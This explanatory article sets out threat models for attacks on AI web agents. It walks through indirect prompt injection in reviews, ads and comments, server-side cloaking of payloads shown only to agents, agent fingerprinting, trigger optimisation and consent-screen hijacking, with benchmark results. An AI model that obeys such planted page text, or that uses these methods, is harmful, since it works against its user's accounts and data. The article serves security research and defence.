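# Threat models for attacks on AI agents that browse the web

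## What is a web agent, and what does a threat model of one contain?

A web agent is a system in which a language model reads web pages and acts on them for a user. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as finding and booking a flight, and the system opens sites, fills in forms and presses buttons until it has finished or needs an answer from the user. Some agents are whole browsers. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas put an assistant in a side panel so that the user and the agent can work on the same page, as Wang, Chen and colleagues describe in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). Others, such as Browser Use and Skyvern, are open-source frameworks that developers build into their own software.

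Software could control browsers before language models existed. *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025), a presentation for the web-standards body W3C, uses the example of copying Barcelona's public holidays into a work calendar. A programmer can write a script for the two sites involved, but an agent can do the task without one because its model works out the steps from the pages. However, the model's output can vary even when its input does not, and the model cannot always distinguish a legitimate instruction from a malicious one.

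That weakness matters because the agent often works inside its user's accounts. Judging how safe such a system is requires first describing the attacker, and security researchers call that description a threat model.

### One step of the loop

Web agents work in a loop, which *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as observing the page, choosing the next action based on the user's goal, applying it to the live page, and observing again. The loop ends when the agent completes the task, can make no progress, or decides to stop.

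Suppose the user wants the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday, and the agent has reached an airline's results page. The harness, the software that shows the model pages and carries out its clicks and typing, prepares a description of the page. The description used in the experiments of *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web agents, contains the user's task, the page's address, the previous action, a numbered list of the page's elements, and a screenshot of the part in view. The model, which only produces text, picks element 42, the "Select" button beside an €89 fare, and returns a short command to click it. The harness performs the click, the airline's site loads a passenger form, and the next step begins with a description of that form.

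The harness also keeps a history of the task, so data from one page stays available after the agent has moved on to another, as Wang and colleagues point out. The passport number that the agent typed into the airline's form may still be part of the model's input when the agent opens a hotel site. The model also often takes several seconds to answer, and the page can change in that time. Jiang and colleagues found an everyday case on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area that a reader would click. A person notices the change, but an agent that chose its target a few seconds earlier clicks on the advertisement.

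### How an agent reads a page, and where it runs

A browser turns a page's code, chiefly HTML, into a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model). From the DOM it derives a more compact accessibility tree, which lists buttons, links, headings and form fields with their labels. Screen readers for blind users rely on this tree. Finally, the browser draws the page as an image. An agent can work from any of the three. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) classifies Browser Use as working mainly from the code, AutoGen's WebSurfer agent mainly from the accessibility tree, and Skyvern, OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Claude and Gemini mainly from screenshots. Many products mix these methods.

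A web agent can read a page as a screenshot, as code, or as an accessibility tree, and the choice determines what reaches the model. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to see a button lower down the page, while one that works from the code may receive that button at once, along with text that the page's styling hides from people. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a weakness of the accessibility tree. Whoever writes the page also writes the labels, and can change what an element appears to be to the agent without changing what a person sees.

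None of these formats normally records who wrote what. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample from a shop's page as an agent receives it. The product's name and price, a customer's review and the last digits of the user's saved card are consecutive lines in the same list, and nothing marks the review as written by a stranger.

Agents also differ in where the browser runs. A local agent runs on the user's own machine, often in a browser profile that stays logged in between sessions. It can act in any account where the user is signed in, and some local agents can also read files or secret keys stored on the machine. A cloud agent drives a browser on the provider's computers. It has no direct route to the user's files, and the user has to log in to each site inside the remote browser, which Onofri calls a "browser within browser". Once the user has logged in, an attacker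 who steers a cloud agent can do as much harm in that account as one who steers a local agent. The two look different to a website because a cloud agent's requests usually come from a data centre's network address, which few human visitors have, whereas a local agent shares its user's home or office connection.

### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can rarely talk to an agent directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, to replace or alter the user's task. Researchers call the planted content the payload. In an example from *Prismata* (2026), Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow from an honest, uncompromised shop. Eve has posted a review of that bow containing instructions for the agent to reply with the customer's credit card details.

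The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the page's content together as text, and can use only its training and the wording to decide which to obey. Developers train models to favour the user's instructions, with uneven success.

### Fingerprinting and cloaking

Browser fingerprinting recognises a visitor from traits of the browser and device. A site can collect the User-Agent string (which gives the browser's name and version), the screen resolution, the language settings and the installed fonts, and the combination often identifies a single visitor without any cookie. Kang and colleagues add that the way a program opens an encrypted connection gives clues about its networking software, and that the rhythm of typing, scrolling and mouse movement gives clues about the person or program operating the page. They cite a study by Crichton and others of more than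 150,000 users, which found that a user loses 78–85% of their anonymity from behaviour alone within the first minute of a browsing session.

Advertisers use fingerprints to track people, and site owners use them to spot bots. In *A Whole New World* (2025), Zychlinski argues that agents are easier to recognise than people because so many share the same automation software. Depending on the traits it collects, a site may learn only that software is driving the browser or also identify the product.

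In cloaking, a server infers what kind of visitor has arrived and serves different content accordingly. Long before web agents existed, search spammers gave a search engine's crawler a page written to rank well and gave everyone else the ordinary one. Phishing gangs showed a fake login page to likely victims and an innocent page to visitors from security companies' network addresses, which kept the fraud online for longer. The crudest way to identify a visitor is by its User-Agent string. Other methods check the visitor's network address against a list or test whether the visitor runs JavaScript, which some crawlers do not.

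Zychlinski proposes aiming the same technique at agents. The site shows people and security crawlers a harmless page, and shows the agent one that carries a payload. Cloaking hides the attack from a user who opens the address to check what the agent read, and from any crawler that the site has recognised. Injection can work without cloaking, as Eve's review does even though every shopper can see it.

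### The three parts of a threat model

The standard account of what a threat model should contain comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say it should state assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that a claim of security without these assumptions is hardly scientific, because either no experiment could contradict it or any experiment could.

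The attacker's goal defines what counts as a successful attack. A defence that stops an attacker from stealing the passenger's card number may do nothing to stop one who wants the agent to book a more expensive flight. A good statement of the goal is precise enough for a machine to check. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) studies agents that grant outsiders access to a user's account, and counts an attack as successful when the service completes a grant that the user's task did not authorise.

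Capabilities are what the attacker can do and, just as important, what they cannot. Hossen's attacker writes text on one page that the agent reads, and may have registered an application that requests access. The attacker has no control over the user's task, the agent's prompt, the model, the browser or the network. A threat model needs such limits because an attacker who controls the browser, for example, has no need of injection.

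A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the target. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the agent and see its actions and reasoning, but cannot read its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the model's parameters. Hossen's attacker knows the framework, the model and the defence. Carlini and colleagues insist on assuming that the attacker knows the defence, following Kerckhoffs' principle from nineteenth-century cryptography. Under this principle, a designer should assume that the enemy knows how the system works, and may rely on secrecy only for something small, such as a key, that is easy to replace and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system.

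Zychlinski's threat model has the same three parts. The attacker wants to hijack the agent without the user noticing, controls a web server that can respond differently to different visitors, and knows some of the traits that distinguish agents from people.

### Why "secure" means nothing by itself

Two results for a defence called SOPGuard show how much depends on these assumptions. SOPGuard builds on the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address, so two pages on one shop's domain normally share an origin. The policy does not stop an agent from reading a card number on one site and typing it into another. Wang and colleagues therefore built SOPGuard to label each piece of data with its origin and to ask the user before the agent writes it to a different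 one. In their tests, the undefended browser leaked data in every run for some pairs of sites. With SOPGuard, the violation rate on their benchmark fell to 0.00.

A few months later, Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard on their own benchmark with five recent models, and between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded.

Both results can be right. Wang and colleagues counted only data that crosses from one origin to another. The later benchmark also counts leaks within a single site, such as private account details posted in a public comment, and actions the user never wanted. Its attacker is also stronger. Wang and colleagues' attacker had to write text that a real model would follow, whereas Zverev and colleagues let theirs dictate the model's output whenever untrusted text had reached the model, and measured what the harness would still let through. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence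 of how often an injection would succeed against a user today. They also don't show that SOPGuard is broken in Carlini and colleagues' sense, since its guarantee never covered what happens inside one origin. They do suggest that this guarantee is narrower than many buyers of a "secure" browser would assume.

SPIDES, the defence that Zverev and colleagues propose, blocked every attack in the same tests, but this result also depends on certain conditions. The operators of trusted sites must label which parts of their pages come from strangers and which are confidential, and users must hold accounts only on sites whose operators they trust. Its designers acknowledge that the labels still cannot distinguish between all recipients within a site, so some leaks within a site could get through.

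### The web attacker, and a visitor who follows written instructions

Browser security had a standard attacker model well before language models could use browsers. In *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security*, Akhawe, Barth and colleagues define a "web attacker" who runs at least one web server, owns some domain names with valid certificates, and can answer requests with any content. This attacker cannot eavesdrop on or forge anyone else's traffic. They have to wait for visitors, but can attract them cheaply. In an earlier experiment, the researchers bought more than 50,000 advertising impressions for $30. The attacker's scripts run in a visitor's browser, but the same-origin policy confines them. A stronger variant, the gadget attacker, can also place limited content on honest sites, such as a link in a blog comment.

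Akhawe and colleagues call their assumptions about the user the most delicate part of the model. They assume that the user may well visit the attacker's site but is "not confused" by it, meaning that they check the address bar and enter confidential information only on the site they intend. Under this assumption, words on a page are harmless as long as the scripts stay confined.

A web agent undermines the separation between sites because it can read text on an attacker's page and then act on other sites with the user's logins. This most helps the gadget attacker, who can place content on an honest site. A well-run forum strips scripts out of comments, but it can't strip out the sentences, and those can be enough to direct an agent. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, a term from Norm Hardy's account of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing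 file and also let its callers choose the name of the output file. When a caller gave the billing file's name, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, without checking whether the caller was allowed to do so.

Hossen tested this on web agents in two scenarios. In one, the user asks only for a summary of a page. A short note on the page claims that work is blocked until someone clears an access review, and links to the service's real consent screen, where the agent presses "Approve access" for an outside application. Across both scenarios, the agent took the unauthorised action in all 73 undefended runs, and in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the malicious one. The usual protection against forged requests would not help, because the agent submits the service's real form from the user's real session. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model at the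 time, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded when the prompt said that only the user's task can authorise a grant.

The study is small, covering two models in one framework, on test pages whose server never requires user confirmation. When the user had named one account and the page specified another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong one in all five runs and GPT-5.5 never did. Akhawe and colleagues preferred to ask how powerful an attacker must be to defeat a mechanism, rather than whether the mechanism is secure. By that measure, Hossen's attacker needed little control, only a place to post a few sentences and an application registered with the service, though his threat model also assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the target agent.

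## What can an attacker control?

Hossen's attacker needed little more than a place to post text that an agent would read. Other attackers buy advertising space, run websites, or push their pages up an agent's search results. Almost anybody can post text, while the other positions take money or skill, and a success rate measured for one kind of attacker is often a poor guide to the rate for another. None of these attackers needs access to the victim's agent, and *Mind the Web* (2025) argues that attacks requiring such access are unrealistic in most cases.

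*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts the same attacks differently, by the part of the agent that each targets. It uses "trap" for any content designed to manipulate, deceive or exploit a visiting agent, and distinguishes six types. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* lists their targets as perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics between several agents, and the human supervisor. According to Franklin, researchers have demonstrated at least one attack of every type. The scheme is useful to a developer looking for the weak part of an agent, but less useful for working out who could carry out an attack, since a single shop review and an entire fraudulent shop might both target the agent's reasoning.

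### Posting on someone else's site

The weakest attacker is anyone with an account on an honest site, roughly the gadget attacker of Akhawe and colleagues. This attacker can write a comment, review or forum post and choose which product or thread to put it under. They can't change the page's layout, open a pop-up, edit what others have written or see who reads the post. A moderator may also delete the post.

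Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built the *WASP* benchmark around this attacker because they thought earlier tests had been too generous to the attacker. They ran private copies of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and of a Reddit-like forum, and let the attacker only create issues, posts and comments. They wrote 21 attacker goals that an agent could carry out on those sites, such as deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as its owner, or changing the email address on the user's account. They paired each goal with two harmless user tasks (adding a thumbs-up to an issue, for example) and two wordings of the injection, for a total of 84 tests. They used a language model to judge from the agent's log whether the injection had diverted the agent from its task, and a program to check on the site whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

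Depending on the model and its set-up, agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of tests but completed the attacker's task in only 0% to 17%. To find out why, the researchers labelled one GPT-4o agent's actions by hand. Its first step served the attacker in nearly half the cases, but it then often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. Successful attacks used ordinary steps. In one, a user asked the agent to upvote a post, and the agent followed a link to the account settings, typed in the attacker's email address and saved the change.

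Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security through incompetence", and it was never reassuring. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did worst on both measures. The injection diverted it in 72 of the 84 tests, and it completed the attacker's goal in 14. Agents have become much more capable since early 2025. Hossen's undefended agents, running on newer models, took the unauthorised action every time, although his attack ended with a single button press, while most of the goals in WASP take several correct steps in a row. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports a lower success rate than Hossen's. Injections in interface elements succeeded in 25% of tasks on average across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, neither of which is a current model.

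WASP favours the attacker in two ways. Every test sends the agent to the page with the injection, so the rates don't account for the chance that a real agent would never visit it. In the main tests, the attacker also knows the user's task and can present the malicious step as part of it. When Evtimov and colleagues removed that knowledge, the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 was diverted fell from 50% to 32%, and the agent completed none of the attacker's goals. A commenter who can guess the task has an advantage, and guessing is easy on many pages, since most agents that open a product page are there to buy or compare products.

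### Buying an advertisement

An advertiser pays to place content on other people's sites, often on many at once and at very low cost. The advertiser may be able to supply images, links and code, while a commenter can usually supply only plain text. But the advertiser cannot control the rest of the page, and the advertising network can refuse the ad. Many ads also load in a frame, a separate page displayed inside the main one. If the frame comes from a different origin, the same-origin policy stops its scripts from reading or altering the page around it.

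An agent may not respect that boundary. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven agentic browsers and found that their makers differed widely on which web content the agent may read and act on. The researchers carried out a complete cross-origin attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found that several of the other browsers met the preconditions for one.

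The ad can also contain text that people don't see. In one threat model from *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, the attacker buys a banner and hides instructions in its accessibility labels. In another, the attacker buys a pop-up that contains hidden text.

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, measured what such hidden text could achieve if a computer, instead of a person, composed it. Their agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, and read pages through the accessibility tree. The attacker adds a "trigger", a string of characters that need not make sense to a person, and an algorithm keeps altering it to make the model more likely to return one chosen command. A trigger tuned to a single request would be of little use because the attacker doesn't know what the next user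 will want, so Johnson and colleagues searched for one trigger $t$ that works in many prompts at once:

$$\min_{t} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y \mid a_i \, t \, b_i)$$

Here $y$ is the command the attacker wants, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the parts of the $i$-th sample prompt before and after the trigger. The smaller the sum, the more probable the command is across all $n$ prompts.

One study tuned a trigger for each of five real websites on 25 user requests, then tested it on 200 requests for the same site. The lowest success rate was 83%, for a trigger that made the agent click a banner on a tour operator's page that stood in for a malicious advertisement. Most of the failures it describes occurred when the request had only one sensible action, such as clicking the logo to return to the homepage, or when the model began to explain its reasoning instead of giving a command.

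The 83% figure overstates what an advertiser could do today. Each trigger was tailored to one website, whereas an ad appears on many. When Johnson and colleagues tuned a trigger on eight login pages and tried it on eleven others, it leaked the username or password on six of the new pages, and both on three of those six. That experiment also assumes a malicious browser extension that inserts text into login pages, and an extension with that much access could probably read the password itself. The method also requires the model's weights, which the makers of most commercial agents do not release, and the triggers failed on two other models. *Harness Matters* (2026) notes that adversarial examples (inputs altered almost imperceptibly to cause errors) also tend to be tailored to one model, and concludes that ordinary prompt injection and deceptive page design are the main practical risks.

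### Owning the whole site

An attacker who runs a site, or has broken into one, controls everything on it. They can label a button one thing and make it do another, spread a deception over several pages, run scripts, and record whatever visitors type. They can't read other sites directly or present a valid certificate for a domain they don't control. If the site serves everyone the same code, a suspicious user or a security crawler can find the payload.

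This attacker may not need an injection. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) criticises earlier research for concentrating on injected instructions and neglecting the tricks that fraudsters have long played on people. The study lists 20 attacks of both kinds and implements 18 of them. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a more harmful form, because the agent couldn't tell a step in its task from a step in the fraud. Fourteen of the attacks worked on four major models from several vendors. Removing every sentence that reads like an instruction would therefore not stop all of these attacks. The results on four models show that the weakness is common, but not how often it leads to harm.

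Success rates for this attacker can also mislead. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites two earlier attacks, WIPI and EIA, in which manipulated pages made agents leak private data at rates of up to 70%. Evtimov and colleagues object that such experiments often give the attacker so much control that there is no point in hijacking the agent. For example, an attacker who controls the form on a shop's checkout page already receives every customer's card number, whether a person or an agent fills it in.

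The objection is strong for data that the site would receive anyway, but weaker when the agent carries data from elsewhere. For example, an agent may still have a passport number in its history from an airline's site. If a hotel site persuades the agent to type that number into a comment box, the hotel site gains data it would not get from an ordinary booking. A fair test of a site owner's attack counts only data that the site could not have obtained by asking.

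### Choosing a page for each visitor

The next attacker, like the one Zychlinski describes, runs a server that can cloak, showing the payload to agents while hiding it from people. The server can also withdraw the payload after one visit or try different wording on different agents. Cloaking removes the site owner's main difficulty, but it doesn't give the attacker more control over the model, which may still ignore the text. It also fails whenever the server misclassifies an agent as a person.

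Cloaking also depends on observing the visitor. A passive attacker only records what an agent reveals during a normal visit, while an active attacker changes what the agent reads or can click. A passive attacker can't make the agent do anything, but may learn which addresses it opens, how quickly it moves between them and what it types into the site's forms. How much the attacker sees depends on its position. Someone who has posted a comment normally sees none of this, because the honest site's server handles the visit. An advertiser whose own server delivers the ad sees at least the request for it, and a site owner can record the whole visit. A server that cloaks is passive until it has guessed what kind of visitor it has, and active after that. Scripts that test how the browser responds fall between passive and active, and a careful agent could in principle notice them.

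### Bringing agents to the page

All the attackers described so far have to wait for an agent to reach their content. An attacker who can influence search results can make that more likely, because an agent asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon will often start with a search and open one of the first few links. They can also make an AI search assistant more likely to recommend their product. They can't change other people's pages, and a high ranking is of little use for hijacking an agent unless the ranked page contains something harmful.

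The best measurements concern people who try to influence AI search by writing instructions into their own pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from two services that scan the internet for servers. It confirmed 15,387 injected prompts. Of these, 1,521 were meant to manipulate reputations, mostly by telling the model to promote a product, write only positive reviews or cite the page as the authoritative source. A few dozen were meant to make hiring software favour a job candidate.

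To test whether such text works, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different prompts from the whole collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, in 5,200 runs. When models received a page as plain text, they followed the injected prompt 3.9% of the time, and the small models did so 8% of the time. The rate was 1.1% when models received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot, perhaps because these formats showed that the text was hidden. About a fifth of the HTML runs produced no usable answer, mainly because the page was too long for the model, which partly explains the low HTML rate. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection in its output but still followed it.

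The models were only writing summaries, so they could not take actions and held nothing an attacker could steal. Like WASP, the experiment also starts with the model already on the page. An estimate of real risk would have to multiply the measured rates by the chance that an agent reaches the page, which this attacker is trying to increase.

### What the agent may reach

The ladder ranks attackers by what they control, and ranking them by the harm they can do would give a different order. In WASP, a comment could threaten a whole software project because the agent was logged in to the user's account. Without that login, the same comment could not have caused the agent to delete anything. For several goals, the table lists the least an attacker must control and what the agent must contribute.

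| Attacker's goal | Least the attacker must control | What the agent must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a project or take over an account | A post or comment on that site | A login there with sufficient rights |
| Send private data to an outside server | A post or comment, and a server to receive the data | Sight of the data, and freedom to open outside addresses |
| Obtain a payment | Text on any page the agent reads | A means of payment it can use without asking |
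| Earn clicks | An advertisement | The ability to click |
| Collect card numbers typed at a checkout | The checkout page | The card number, with no injection needed |
| Promote a product in AI answers | A page that a search assistant reads | Nothing beyond reading |
| Keep the payload out of the user's sight if they check the page | A server that treats visitors differently | Traits by which the server can recognise it |

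An attacker with the lowest level of control can still achieve several of the most damaging goals if the agent has enough access. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint consider an assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk, and one that can send email, run commands or make payments a high-impact target.

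Users can easily give an agent more access than they realise. In the threat model of *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), the attacker has no access to the user's computer or browser profile, but the agent can use both, including the usernames and passwords saved in the profile. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several agentic browsers that ranged from spreading false information to leaking data from one site to another. The security firm compares these attacks to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside a trusted site's page, and cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request with the user's login attached. Browser makers and site owners spent years containing both problems, but an agent that moves freely between tabs can bring back their effects without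 any malicious script.

PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* summarises the PleaseFix demonstrations, in which hostile emails, social posts, calendar invitations and web pages redirected ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome. The attacks reached email, files, accounts and services running on the user's own machine, and requests for the user's approval did not stop all of them. PointGuard AI sells security products, but it notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

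The agent's privileges therefore belong in the threat model alongside the attacker's capabilities. A developer who can't stop strangers from posting reviews can still decide whether the agent that reads those reviews is also signed in to the user's bank.

### What scans of the open web have found

In the Common Crawl part of Khodayari and colleagues' data, site operators had written 80.6% of these prompts. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. Prompts from an attacker like WASP's are therefore rare on the public web so far, at least among those with wording that a keyword search can find.

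Most of those site operators don't appear to be targeting an agent's user. The largest group of prompts, nearly 8,900, was meant to disrupt any system that read them, usually by demanding random numbers or other nonsense. More than 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The practice is also rare. A search of Common Crawl found 9,676 affected pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched, on 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

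Google published its own scan in April 2026, also using Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, harmless guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep agents away, including one that lured them to a page of text that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data or delete files on the user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that academics had already published.

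Google's most quoted result is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret because Google doesn't give the number of cases, which could have risen from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the snapshots. The figure suggests growing interest, but it can't show how often agents encountered these pages or followed their instructions.

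Forcepoint's researchers, who reported in the same week, looked for live payloads and found some meant to get money. According to Help Net Security, one contained a complete PayPal transaction, with steps for an agent that could make payments, and another was meant to send money to a donation link on Stripe, a payment service. A third seemed to test which AI systems would respond. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of the same templates on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. That may be right, but a shared template is weak evidence of a shared author because people copy wording they have seen elsewhere. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates account for 95% of all prompts, including many that site owners use to protect their own pages.

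All these counts are probably too low. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling, which excludes most social media and the private accounts where agents do their most sensitive work. Keyword searches miss prompts in other languages, disguised wording and text inside images. The archive may also miss advertisements that load only when someone opens the page.

Cloaked pages are even harder to count. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages with prompts in their visible structure, about a third of those prompts were gone. The owners might have removed them, or the sites might have been showing automated browsers different content, so the researchers checked the pages by hand in an ordinary browser window. This check can expose a site that hides its payload from automated visitors, but it would miss one that shows the payload only to a particular agent,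 because the crawler and the researcher would both see a clean page.

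## What can an attacker know?

A server that cloaks must identify the type of visitor before choosing which page to serve. Its accuracy depends on what its owner knows about web agents. Zychlinski's threat model distinguishes general knowledge of automated browsers from knowledge of a particular agent.

### Zychlinski's threat model

Zychlinski gives the attacker two goals. The main one is to hijack a web agent so that it does something unauthorised, such as sending out private data, installing malware or manipulating social media. The other, which he calls critical, is to hide the attack from the user and from standard security crawlers. The attacker controls a web server and can program it to analyse each request and vary the response. The attacker can also build a page that looks harmless but contains a hidden payload.

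The attacker also knows technical features that distinguish agents' traffic from people's. These may be general, such as the signatures of common automation frameworks, or specific, such as the fingerprint of a popular commercial agent.

Zychlinski distinguishes general signs of automation from knowledge of specific agents in a single sentence and does not develop the distinction. The attack he describes uses both. The server looks for general signs (traces of automation software, data-centre addresses, odd browser properties and unnatural behaviour), and it also checks for the User-Agent strings and network addresses of known agents. It then serves one of two pages, and any visitor it can't identify gets the harmless one. Specific knowledge may help this server recognise more agents, but it doesn't change what the server does to them. Zychlinski mentions that an attacker who has identified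 the underlying model could tailor later attacks to its weaknesses, but his procedure has no step for doing so.

His description of what the attacker knows also covers only how to recognize an agent. In his experiment, the page asked the agent for a secret by the name of the setting that held it, and an attacker could not learn that name from a browser fingerprint.

### The split as two probabilities

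Let $x$ stand for everything the server has observed about a visit, such as the request headers, the network address and the rhythm of typing. An attacker with general knowledge estimates the probability that software is driving the browser. An attacker with specific knowledge estimates the probability that the agent of one product, $j$, is driving it. Each shows the payload when the estimate passes a threshold:

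$$\text{general: } P(\text{automated} \mid x) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{specific: } P(\text{product } j \mid x) > \tau_j$$

The two estimates are linked, because every visit by an agent is automated:

$$P(\text{product } j \mid x) = P(\text{automated} \mid x) \times P(\text{product } j \mid \text{automated}, x)$$

An attacker can never be more confident that a visitor is a particular agent product than that it is an agent at all. For example, if an attacker is 90% sure that a visitor is an agent, and three equally common products would all produce the traits observed, the attacker can be only 30% sure of any one product. If attackers act only when they are at least 80% sure, one who targets any agent would attack this visitor, but one who targets a specific product would not.

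Different agents can have the same browser fingerprint. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students carry out tasks on a test website. On a Mac, ChatGPT Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all produced the same fingerprint. A classifier that relied on browser fingerprints labelled every visit with that fingerprint as Atlas, because most such visits in its training data came from Atlas. The right guess also depends on how common each product is among a site's visitors, so an attacker whose visitors mostly use Claude for Chrome should guess Claude instead.

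People also browse by hand in products such as Atlas and Comet, so an attacker may be able to identify the product from a trait of the browser without learning whether the agent or the user is in control. In the formula, "product $j$" therefore has to mean that the product's agent is acting.

The threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. If a correct guess is worth $g$ to the attacker and a wrong one costs $c$, showing the payload pays off on average when $p\,g > (1-p)\,c$, which gives

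$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

An attacker who would lose nine times as much from exposure as they would gain from a success should wait until they are 90% sure the visitor is their target. One who doesn't mind exposure needs almost no certainty, which is why Eve could post her review where every shopper would see it. The kind of mistake also matters. A payload written for Atlas may fail on Comet, but a person who sees it may report the site. An attacker targeting a specific agent can therefore tolerate more doubt about which agent has arrived than about whether the visitor is a person.

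In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assume that a site already knows its visitor is an agent, and try to identify the model behind it. Their data include no visits from humans or other bots. An attacker who is unsure whether a visitor is an agent has to multiply two probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the visitor is an agent, and a 75% chance that it runs a particular model if it is one, the chance that the visitor is running that model is only 60%.

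### Product, harness, model and version

"Specific" knowledge can be about a product such as ChatGPT Atlas, a harness such as Browser Use, a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, or a particular version of any of these. Products, harnesses and models do not form a neat hierarchy, because different products can use the same model and one harness can run many models.

Studies of agent recognition have measured different things under similar names. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria compared whole agents, each with its own harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 models through a single harness, Midscene.js, so that any differences came from the models. Kang and colleagues held the model constant for part of their sample, running three open-source frameworks on GPT-5.4-mini. None of these studies tested whether a site can distinguish successive releases of the same product or harness.

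Knowledge at one level may not carry over to another. A classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on models running in one harness did about as well as guessing when tested on the same models in another. It had learned how a model behaves in combination with a harness, so an attacker who has studied a model in one product may not recognise it in the next. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method will treat two agents as one if they share the same underlying system and make decisions in the same way. A fingerprint identifies a group of agents that look and behave alike, and that group may not match any name a vendor uses.

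Each level also helps an attacker in a different way. An attacker who knows the product may know when the agent asks for approval, and one who knows the harness may know which parts of a page reach the model. Knowing the model may help the attacker choose wording that will influence it, and knowing the version may help them work out whether a published flaw is still open.

### Recognising an agent and understanding it

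Security researchers also classify attackers by how much of a system's inner workings they can see. A black-box attacker can only give the system inputs and observe what it does. A white-box attacker can see everything, including the model's parameters. A grey-box attacker can see some of the system, such as the system prompt or part of the code. These terms describe how well an attacker can study a target, but not whether the attacker can pick that target out among a site's visitors.

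| Kind of knowledge | What the attacker knows | One way to get it | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Software is driving the browser | Common signs of automation frameworks | Which agent it is, or whether a language model is involved at all |
| Identity | The product, harness, model or version | Recording the agent's visits to a test site | How the agent works inside |
| Internals, black-box | How the agent responds to chosen pages | Running a copy of the agent | Its prompts, code and parameters |
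| Internals, grey-box | Part of the design, such as the system prompt | Published code or a leak | The model's parameters |
| Internals, white-box | The code, prompts and parameters | Downloading an open harness and an open model | Who is visiting, and what the user wants |
| Task | What the user has asked for | Guessing from the page the agent opens | Which agent it is, and how it works |
| Defences | Which filters and checks protect the agent | The vendor's publications, or trial and error | Whether a given user has them switched on |

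An attacker can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without most of the others. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false information planted in an agent's memory, assumes an attacker who knows which questions the agent is likely to receive and words the false content to match. This attacker can't see inside the model that searches the memory, doesn't compare different wordings and gets no feedback. By contrast, Johnson and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the model's weights but doesn't know what the next user will ask, and neither study's attacker has to recognise a visitor.

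Some agents' code is public, however, so an attacker who recognises one of these agents can read how it works. Browser Use and Skyvern are two examples, and Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria read the code of both to check their own measurements of how each agent types. Skyvern's code explained an odd pattern they had seen, in which the agent fills in most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters. A site owner who recognises Skyvern therefore has white-box knowledge of the harness, even if the model behind it is closed.

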